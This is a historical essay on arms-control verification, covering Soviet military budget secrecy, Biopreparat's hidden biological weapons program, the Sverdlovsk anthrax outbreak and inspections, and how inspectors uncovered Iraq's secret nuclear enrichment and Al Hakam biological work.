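By 1986 the false budget was undermining Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to persuade the West that his country was not a threat. The Hoover Institution's article traces the argument inside his government through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defense industry official. In November 1986 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to be more open about military matters, but the planning agency considered publishing the true budget "impermissible". Oleg Beliakov, the party secretary for the defense industry, then proposed making up an acceptable number. He said it should include the 20 billion rubles already public and be "not worse", as a share of national product, than in the capitalist countries.

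Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, opposed disclosure because he thought the true figure would look too small. "Who would believe that the USSR had such a small military budget?" he asked. To defend the figure, the government would have to explain Soviet prices and wages, and foreign customers would find out how little the weapons they were buying cost to make. He also saw some use in the myth of enormous military spending, since it gave people a reason for their low standard of living.

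On May 30, 1989, Gorbachev put Soviet military spending at 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4 percent of gross domestic product, compared with 5.9 percent in the United States. The figure met both of Beliakov's conditions, which is a reason for caution but does not prove that officials invented it. About a month earlier, the CIA and DIA had estimated 110 to 125 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. CIA analysts later concluded that spending in 1989 could have been as high as 130 to 160 billion.

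Subsidies probably account for much of the difference. Adding Steinberg's 44.7 billion rubles of subsidies for 1988 to the official 77.3 billion for 1989 gives 122 billion, compared with his upper limit of 133 billion for total military spending in 1989. The near-perfect match between SIPRI and the revised Soviet budget for 1980 is therefore weak evidence that SIPRI's estimate was accurate. Both figures may be roughly right at the prices the Defense Ministry paid but still well below what the weapons cost the country.

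### What officials said after 1991

Estimates of the Soviet military burden still differed after the Soviet Union collapsed. Masliukov and Glubokov stood by the 1989 figure but listed further items, such as investment in arms factories and stocks for industrial mobilization, that would have raised the burden to 10 percent of GNP. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that he had found it to be 20 percent when he took office, but he did not explain where that figure came from.

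Harrison also examines a photocopied report, dated January 1981, that reached a British economist unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. It puts spending for 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles, far above any Western estimate. If its prices are what they appear to be, the burden was between 22 and 25 percent of GNP. But its main categories take exactly 40, 25, 10 and 10 percent of the five-year total, and no real budget divides so neatly. Harrison scores its authenticity at 21 out of 40, or about even odds, and it is too doubtful to weigh against the other estimates.

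An accurate total for Soviet military spending may never have existed. Senior Russian military sources said that only four men had access to the figure, and CIA analysts suspected that even the government did not know the full scale of the subsidies. Secrecy misled foreigners and also kept Soviet statisticians from accounting consistently for military spending.

### Counting weapons and costing them

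The building-block method worked best for large weapons at fixed or visible sites. By 1985 the CIA could report that the Soviet missile force had grown from just over 200 launchers to almost 1,400 in twenty years, a count that did not depend on ruble prices. The agency was slower to detect changes in production. Until 1982 it reported that military spending was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. A review then showed that weapons purchases had been flat since the mid-1970s. Noren recalls that senior officials at the CIA and in the Defense Department, which was in the middle of its own buildup, strongly resisted this finding. Even with purchases flat, the Soviet Union bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles and more than 15,000 tanks between 1976 and 1983.

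Even analysts who agreed on the weapons found it much harder to estimate the burden on the Soviet economy. A draft report for NATO among the CIA's 1985 papers put it at 13 to 14 percent of GNP in 1970 prices and 14 to 16 percent in current prices. Estimates in this range were good enough to show that the published budget was far too low and that military spending took a much larger share of the Soviet economy than of the American one. They could not show whether the Soviet economy could sustain that spending, and Akhromeev, for one, seems to have thought his forces were cheap.

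In December 1989 the Soviet government published counts of its weapons, including 63,900 tanks, 8,207 combat aircraft and 157 major surface ships (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Foreign governments could check these counts with satellites and inspectors, but they had no similar way to check the new defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles. According to the Hoover Institution's article, the disclosure and verification of forces did more than the new budget to make possible the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991.

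## Biopreparat: biological weapons inside the Soviet pharmaceutical industry, 1972–1992

Satellites could see Soviet missiles and tanks, but they reveal little about a biological weapons program because the work goes on indoors, in buildings that any country with a large drug industry needs. A state also doesn't need large stockpiles if it has factories ready to produce the weapons. From 1974 the Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, which was officially part of the civilian microbiology industry and did make medicines. Foreign governments knew little about its purpose until the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

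### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents for use as weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official texts, which gave them a special responsibility for it. According to Lawfare, the convention now has 188 member states.

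The convention has no inspectors and no counterpart to the IAEA. Members are politically but not legally bound to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories, and some don't. In 2026 five of the 32 NATO members did not submit one, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists only one such complaint, which Russia made in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and calls the allegation debunked.

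Members may also do defensive research, such as developing vaccines. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) called peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable", because public health scientists and weapons scientists both need to know how easily a microbe infects people and how much it costs to grow. A state that wanted to break the convention could therefore give a lawful explanation for most of what an outsider might find.

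### Why the Soviet program grew

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. Zilinskas (2016), who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet government decided to expand its own program at about the same time. The Soviet program dated from the late 1920s, but by the end of the 1960s it had stagnated, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

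Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was the most effective advocate for rebuilding the program around genetic engineering. He knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West's and that military money was the quickest way to catch up. He reportedly said that the party leadership would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal. Several former scientists said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the money and influence. If they were right, he promoted weapons as a way to fund biology. The state would soon use biology to hide its weapons work.

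Soviet officials also distrusted the American decision. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories in the United States that were being converted into cancer research centers, and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the buildings were much as the Army had left them. Senior Soviet intelligence officers probably knew the Americans had stopped. But the KGB, the security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the American program was continuing and that the Soviet Union had to match it.

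### The order of April 1974

A top-secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and called for the creation of Biopreparat. Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave new microbiology laboratories a good civilian reason to exist just as the weapons program needed them.

On April 24, 1974, the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, formally created Biopreparat, whose name means "biological preparation". David Kelly, a British inspector who later visited its institutes, gives the date as 1973 (Kelly (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*), perhaps because planning began before the order. All three men who ran Biopreparat from 1974 to 2001 held military rank in the reserves, and two were generals. Their ranks were unusual for the heads of a medicine maker and might have been a clue to anyone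 who knew of them.

Biopreparat took over plants and staff from a wartime mobilization system that was already more than fifteen years old. On June 26, 1974, it received several factories, including the chemical works at Berdsk, near Novosibirsk, and at Omutninsk, northeast of Kirov. The government had ordered both in the late 1950s as civilian microbiology plants that could switch to making biological agents in wartime. A technical bureau founded in 1958 had designed equipment for such plants and kept their military sections ready for use, and most of its key staff also moved to Biopreparat.

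By 1988 Biopreparat had about forty facilities in fifteen cities. Most estimates of its staff fall between 30,000 and 40,000, but The Spectator (1993), drawing on the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, put the number at 25,000, and others exceed 50,000. The estimates may differ partly because they count different people, since some sites were only workshops or garages. The Spectator put Biopreparat's annual budget in the 1980s at 100 million rubles. That is about 0.1 percent of the military spending Moscow announced in 1989, far too little for foreign analysts to have found by studying Soviet budgets.

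Biopreparat took its orders from the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate, which hid behind a post office box number. The ministry had its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and an open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat supplied research, scientists and production plants, while the military kept control of testing and of plans for using the weapons. The health and agriculture ministries had smaller roles. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of the program, where it provided respectability as well as expertise that it could pass on to the military. Foreigners later learned a good deal about Biopreparat but very little about the rest of the program.

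### Real drugs and cover stories

Biopreparat's civilian business was its best cover. By the late 1980s it controlled Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and it dealt with Western drug companies. For his book *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the historian Anthony Rimmington interviewed British firms that had worked with it. A visiting executive could discuss real products with people who knew how to make them. The civilian share of Biopreparat's work is uncertain. Some estimates put it at not much more than 15 percent at any site, which is hard to reconcile with its control of the country's essential medicines.

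Soviet officials used cover stories, which they called "legends", for work that could not be explained as part of the drug business. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how these worked. An outsider who learned that an institute was studying a dangerous virus would be told that it was developing a vaccine. A local official who asked about the institute's work would be told that it was doing secret research on defense against biological attack. This answer explained both the microbes and the guards, and it discouraged further questions.

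The defensive cover story was especially useful because the Soviet Union had a real defensive program, Problem 5, led by the health ministry's anti-plague institutes, which protected the country from dangerous diseases. Most of the institutes' scientists knew nothing about the offensive program, code-named Ferment, even though Biopreparat used their research and microbe collections. They could honestly have told a foreign visitor that their work was defensive.

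Many thousands of people worked in the program, but secrecy kept most of them from knowing enough to contradict its cover. Zilinskas reports that the program was more highly classified than nuclear weapons, because the convention had made it illegal, and that those who needed to know about it held a special "F clearance". Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn how military and party leaders made decisions.

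Factories like Berdsk and Omutninsk had the simplest cover, since in peacetime they made ordinary microbiological products. They could wait for a mobilization order without holding any weapons. But they differed from civilian plants in ways that would not have been obvious from the street. When American and British inspectors visited in 1993 and 1994, they found bomb-resistant production buildings, stricter containment than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines.

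In April 1992 the U.S. Embassy in Moscow (1992) reported that a senior scientist on the fringes of the weapons industry claimed its laboratories would be "easy" to convert to civilian work, since the same specialists and equipment could produce vaccines and medicines. That would make disarmament easier, but a converted laboratory might also be easy to convert back.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

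In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The city contained Compound 19, a military microbiology facility that American intelligence already suspected of weapons work. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified American documents to trace the long argument that followed.

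The first public report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Washington had not known of an emergency that spring, but as further reports came out, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that time. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister.

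In October 1979 the CIA considered the evidence too weak to blame the deaths on a weapons accident, but during 1980 it began calling the evidence circumstantial and "compelling". The Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and veterinarians had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people.

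The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He was not convinced. Most of the reports from Soviet doctors were secondhand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Deaths had also continued for nearly two months. American analysts thought inhaled anthrax should have killed people sooner, so they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from contaminated cattle, but Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that such meat would cause.

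In 1982 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had helped its allies use a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigations, some involving Meselson, eventually found no good support for the charge, which damaged the U.S. government's credibility and gave him more reason to doubt the same agencies about Sverdlovsk. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account of the outbreak in the United States and judged it "completely plausible". A statement printed with Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged both countries to open their declared defense laboratories to each other's scientists.

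The CIA was still calling the Soviet account a fabrication. In 1988 its analysts criticized the Soviet explanation for why so many victims were men: the head of the household got the biggest portion of meat, and drinking had left many men with ulcers or gastritis.

Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him lead a team to Sverdlovsk in June 1992. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. Rediscovered older studies showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms, so the analysts had never needed tainted cattle to explain the late deaths. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that the team interviewed survivors and used Russian public health records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military installation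 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

The map showed where the anthrax came from, but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that very little had escaped, so it could have come from defensive research. American weapons experts thought the release had to be thousands of times larger and therefore came from production. People who had worked in the Soviet program later supported the experts, saying that maintenance staff had failed to replace a vent filter at an anthrax production plant.

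After the accident, the Soviet government moved production capacity to a Biopreparat plant in Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. Suspicion of a military installation had given the program another reason to use civilian cover.

### What photographs left open

Satellite images of Sverdlovsk were most useful when something went wrong outdoors. On an ordinary day, analysts could see fences, storage bunkers and ventilation equipment, all of which a vaccine institute or a defensive laboratory might also have. A fermenter growing microbes for a weapon gives off no signal comparable to the heat and gas from a plutonium plant. Material accounting would not have helped much either, because microbes multiply, and a laboratory can start a large batch from a sample so small that nobody would notice it was gone.

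In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried to get around this by arguing that the Soviet effort was too large for any reasonable defensive or peaceful purpose. The argument was sound in principle, and later evidence showed that American officials had if anything understated the program. But to judge its size, an outsider first had to decide which buildings belonged to it, and Biopreparat's real drug business made that harder. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had, in Kelly's words, "an impressive catalogue" of intelligence, yet it took a defector to get the attention of senior policymakers.

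### Pasechnik and the argument in Moscow

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad. In October 1989, while visiting France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He told the British his institute's real purpose, which other institutes did similar work, and that the program was using genetic engineering. British officials shared his account with the United States.

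In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal Soviet documents from the papers of Vitalii Kataev that show how officials responded. In December 1989 officials decided to keep claiming that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. The following month the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the matter was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected because this would contradict earlier statements that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

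The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo on the program. Hoffman considers the memo highly selective and evidence that Soviet officials were lying to their own president. In August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." He alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

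It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. The Spectator found it hard to believe that he had not demanded an explanation after so many Western complaints. Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back gradually, which would mean he knew of it three years before Zaikov's memo. But he may still have been misinformed about the program, especially if the officials briefing him wanted to keep it.

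### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. The two sides then had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit, the size of the team, the rules for recording, and vaccinations. Kelly writes that these negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and to prepare a cover story for each institute. German liaison officers gave their army a similar advantage in the 1920s by learning in advance where inspectors were going.

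The team visited four institutes in January 1991, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. They chose places Pasechnik knew well, so they could compare his account with what they saw. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of parts of the main research building, including the plague laboratories, by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said its test chambers were for agricultural projects.

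A visitor without Pasechnik's information might have accepted some of these explanations, since laboratories do impose quarantines and agricultural researchers do use test chambers. The inspectors could not properly examine documents, argued with their hosts over taking samples, and had too little time to investigate the main questions. They left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they had not found a weapon or obtained an admission.

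In December 1991 a Soviet team visited four American sites in return. Three were military sites that had been part of the American program before 1969, and at two the visitors saw decaying storage bunkers, abandoned filling lines and partly dismantled equipment. They said the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this as an attempt to match Western complaints, and the equipment was plainly old. But leftover equipment from a closed program can look suspicious to people who expect an active one.

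Kanatjan Alibekov, an army colonel and deputy director of Biopreparat, was on the Soviet side during these visits. In 1992 he left for the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors before and during the visits. He knew more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, who had run a single institute.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral inspections

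Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were correct. He repeated the admission publicly that spring and told a Russian newspaper, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He said some of his own experts had done everything they could to keep the truth from him. In April he issued a decree promising that Russia would obey the convention.

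New information from defectors made Britain and the United States doubt that the work had stopped, and they protested again in August. In September they and Russia issued a joint statement, the Trilateral Agreement. Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled its production lines and dissolved the responsible department of the Defense Ministry. It also agreed to let the other two countries visit any nonmilitary biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets.

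In November 1992 a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute. By Kelly's account, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work, but the observers thought the inquiry had been superficial.

American and British inspectors then visited sites at Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and at Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. They were entitled to four sites, but the two sides disagreed about what counted as one. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that worried the inspectors. Russia counted each legal entity as a separate site and would open a neighboring building only if the inspectors gave up a visit somewhere else. The inspectors still found evidence of large-scale military preparations since 1975. Over both rounds of visits,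 they saw only seven places, none run by the Defense Ministry.

Russia used its own right to visit American and British companies. The visits to two plants of the American drug company Pfizer caused the most trouble. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm the company's interests, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. Commercial secrecy had helped the Soviet Union hide weapons in a drug industry, and it also made honest drug companies unwilling to admit inspectors. The American industry's opposition contributed to the United States' rejection in 2001 of a proposed inspection system for the convention.

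The visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which the Russians suspected of making anthrax, went smoothly. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Government advisers helped it give the Russians access, and the British government, at least, was satisfied that the company had shown the site had never done prohibited work.

The process then slowed. In 1994 Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their old offensive programs. Russia eventually gave its own account in return, but it fell well short of what the two governments expected. Russia also refused to open its military biological sites, and the three governments could not agree on access to sites in other countries. By the mid-1990s Washington and London had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign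 minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered.

Kelly counts the inspections as a partial success. They confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the institutes they covered. Biopreparat dismantled some equipment at Obolensk and changed the use of some other plants, though perhaps not because of the inspections, since Russia's economic troubles had also forced institutes to look for civilian work. But the inspectors never found conclusive proof, and they later disagreed about whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival. Some of them went on to Iraq, where they encountered another supposedly civilian biology site, the Al Hakam plant.

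### How far to trust the defectors

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. Their accounts were strongest on what they had seen themselves. Pasechnik described specific institutes to the British more than a year before any inspector entered them, and the inspectors found his descriptions accurate. The inspections were not a fully independent test, because his information shaped what the inspectors looked for and how they interpreted what they found. Kelly concedes that other intelligence may have influenced their technical judgments, as is likely whenever the host government refuses to give a full account.

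Other evidence was independent of the defectors. The Kremlin documents show ministers discussing how to keep the program hidden, and Yeltsin had his own sources. In 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent, an American team visited the Stepnogorsk plant and saw the scale of what Biopreparat had built there. Rimmington also used official documents from Russian state archives. Together, these sources leave little doubt that Biopreparat was part of an offensive program.

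The defectors' accounts are much less informative about the military half of the program. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's scientists knew about it mainly from what military colleagues told them at work or while relaxing, and could make only educated guesses about how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. No military officer has spoken about the program except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and the original documents remain classified. Outsiders cannot be sure which half was larger. Zilinskas describes the Defense Ministry's part as the larger, but some estimates put its staff at about 15,000, which would make it much smaller than Biopreparat.

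Alibek's account of Biopreparat's institutes and its deception of inspectors deserves much more confidence than his figures for stocks under military control. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the Soviet Union stored hundreds of tons of anthrax, and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, near several Russian cities, including Moscow. As a colonel and deputy director he was better placed than most to know, and the Soviet production plants were large enough that they could have made those amounts. But no foreign inspector has entered the military sites to check. A defector's memoir also has to interest readers, and someone who has given up a career to reveal a secret has reason to believe it was important.

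### Accusation and denial since 1992

The United States has continued to accuse Russia of breaking the convention. In 2005 the State Department found that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive program, the Arms Control Association (2005) reported. Among other reasons, it cited that Russia refused to provide information and that former Soviet weapons officials still held influential positions. Those were grounds for suspicion, but a government could behave the same way to hide an embarrassing past.

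The U.S. State Department made a firmer finding in April 2025 in its annual compliance report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The report concluded that Russia was violating the convention with an offensive program that had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Secrecy about Russian plague research caused a new dispute in October 2026, after an employee of a Siberian plague research institute died. Officials gave conflicting accounts of the death (Atlantic Council, *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory*, 2026). The United States warned Russia that its failure to disclose details ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over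 Siberia Lab Death* (2026). It also formally requested more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). The death is not evidence of weapons work, since public health researchers can also catch plague. But Soviet anti-plague institutes once provided cover for Biopreparat, and outsiders still cannot visit their successors freely.

Russian officials have withdrawn much of what Yeltsin admitted. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Defense Ministry denied that Compound 19 had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. He said he had compared three explanations on a computer and that sabotage intended to discredit the institute had scored highest. Since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have maintained that the Soviet program was purely defensive and broke no law. In June 2026 the Defense Ministry said that newly declassified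 American documents supported its claims of military biological work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026).

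## Undeclared plants and false alarms in Iraq, Iran and elsewhere, 1981–2026

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has relied on inspectors since the 1970s. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the IAEA checks that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Iraq joined in 1969 and ran a large secret enrichment program through the 1980s without the inspectors noticing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons that it no longer had. The inspectors' earlier failure contributed to this mistake, because after 1991 few governments would accept Iraq's denials without proof.

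### The buildings that inspectors did not enter

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and bomb designers usually want about 90 percent.

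IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store there, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings, which the inspectors could see from the road but had no routine right to enter.

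Iraq's main method used calutrons, machines the United States developed for the Manhattan Project and later abandoned. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and bends their path with a magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are about 1.3 percent lighter than those of the more common uranium-238, so they follow a slightly tighter curve. If the heavier atoms travel in a half circle with a radius of one meter, the lighter ones land about 13 millimeters closer to the start, where a separate pocket collects them. Producing useful amounts this way takes rows of very large magnets and a great deal of electricity.

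Western experts were looking for centrifuges, a newer technology, and many considered calutrons obsolete. Some calutron parts, such as large pieces of soft iron, also looked like parts for ordinary heavy engineering. *EMIS Procurement*, a case study of how Iraq bought them, calls the buying strategy highly successful at advancing the program while keeping it secret. In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer says he had worked out Iraq's plan by 1979, but he didn't write a report on it until 1995, four years after the program became public.

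After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers. It ordered Iraq to declare everything connected with nuclear weapons and told the IAEA to inspect immediately. The first team arrived in May and soon found most of the uranium already in the IAEA's records, so material accounting had worked for the material it covered. Iraqi staff had buried some of the reactor fuel in farmland during the bombing and readily showed the inspectors where.

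The team found only wreckage in the unexplained buildings. Iraqis appeared to have done some of the damage themselves after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, a separate site where Iraq claimed to have made transformers, the inspectors noticed an enormous electrical load and a large number of identical distribution cabinets, which a transformer factory would not have needed.

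Reconnaissance photographs taken just after the team left showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Around the same time, an Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons. Experts who had worked on the American calutrons in the 1940s then studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya and realized that the electricity there was for the same kind of machine.

The second team looked for the discs, which were magnets. Guards at a military camp kept the team out for three days, and the equipment was gone when it got in. Three days later the team arrived without warning at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment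 program.

On July 7, 1991, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 metric tons of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some of this from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted the rest from phosphate ore while making fertilizer. In September inspectors seized documents from the Baghdad headquarters of the program, known as Petrochemical 3. The documents described work on a bomb's detonation system, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a parking lot for days, trying to get the documents back.

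Iraq might have been producing large amounts of bomb material by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Nobody designing an inspection system could have counted on the invasion to prevent this.

### Al Hakam and the missing growth medium

A second UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), searched for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. In 1991 its inspectors visited Al Hakam, an isolated plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad. Coalition aircraft had not bombed it because nobody had identified it as a weapons site before the war. Iraq said the plant made single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried yeast, and workers there were growing yeast.

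UNSCOM made the most progress by examining what Iraq had bought. Bacteria need growth medium, a nutrient mixture that hospitals use in small amounts to diagnose infections. In 1988 an office of Iraq's trade ministry imported nearly 39 metric tons of it. The office really worked for a military research center. The *Compendium*, a history of the program by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, quotes an Iraqi order that the office "will be the civilian cover" for the center. Iraq told UNSCOM that the medium was for hospitals.

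In April 1995, the United Nations (1995) reported that, by Iraq's own account, all the country's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 shipment would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

| Growth medium from the 1988 imports | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Imported | 39 |
| Found in storage | 22 |
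| Not located | 17 |
| Most that hospitals could have used, 1988–1994 | 1.4 |
| Missing with no medical explanation | 15.6 |

The last two figures are based on the assumption that the hospitals used nothing else for seven years. That assumption favors Iraq, because the health ministry kept making its own small purchases.

The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which buy growth medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms and did not include the types hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake and said it had sent the missing 17 tons to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. Officials produced delivery documents but later admitted they had "recreated" them.

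The accounts did not show where Iraq had used the medium, but other evidence pointed to Al Hakam. The building that supposedly housed animals for feeding had expensive filters on both its incoming and outgoing air, which a laboratory working with infectious microbes would need but a feed producer would not. Iraq said it had meant to build one of the world's largest protein plants, yet it could not show a single public announcement of the project. It had also lied to the supplier of a fermenter about where it would install the machine.

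On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made two biological agents in large quantities at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. On August 8 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Nine days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and gave UNSCOM a much fuller account, apparently to preempt anything he might say. Officials then directed the inspectors to his farm, where they found more than half a million pages of documents in a chicken house.

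Iraq first admitted to the biological program five weeks before the defection of Hussein Kamel, who is often credited with exposing it. The growth medium was probably the main reason, although Iraq also hoped that cooperation would end sanctions. Kamel's defection led to the second admission, that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents by January 1991. An October report by the United Nations (1995) gives these numbers and puts Al Hakam's 1990 output at about 6,000 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 liters of anthrax. All of these figures come from Iraqi statements.

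Al Hakam's civilian work after 1991 was real but hardly worth the effort. In 1993 it had about 125 employees and turned brewery waste into 9.8 tons of feed, or less than 80 kilograms per employee. It also made a bacterial pesticide. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, that the pesticide was cover for keeping the equipment. UNSCOM's tests found that the average particle in the powder was 1 to 10 microns across, a good size for an agent meant to be inhaled, although farmers applied the pesticide to corn with a spoon. UNSCOM had Al Hakam destroyed in June 1996.

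### From missing tons to the invasion of 2003

UNSCOM had been right to treat the missing growth medium as a sign of guilt. The same reasoning worked badly for the weapons Iraq had made before 1991, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them, along with many of the records, in the summer of 1991. The Security Council had ordered it to let inspectors supervise the destruction. The Control Commission had faced a similar problem in Germany, where nobody could confirm what the army said it had destroyed in 1919.

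Suppose Iraq made M tons of an agent, destroyed D tons while inspectors watched, and destroyed S tons on its own. The hidden stock is then M − D − S. Since nobody could measure S, the hidden stock might be anything from zero to M − D, and anyone who distrusted Iraq would choose the higher number.

Iraq said it had scattered 247 tons of one ingredient for the nerve agent VX over open ground and in pits, and that bombing had destroyed 213 tons of another. Inspectors found traces of both chemicals at the sites Iraq had named, but the traces could not show how much of either had been there. UNSCOM therefore reported that it could not account for ingredients for at least 200 tons of VX.

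Iraq had earned this distrust. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when the real number was 83, to hide that it had been building its own missile engines. It also lied about the size of its VX program until the documents from the farm exposed it.

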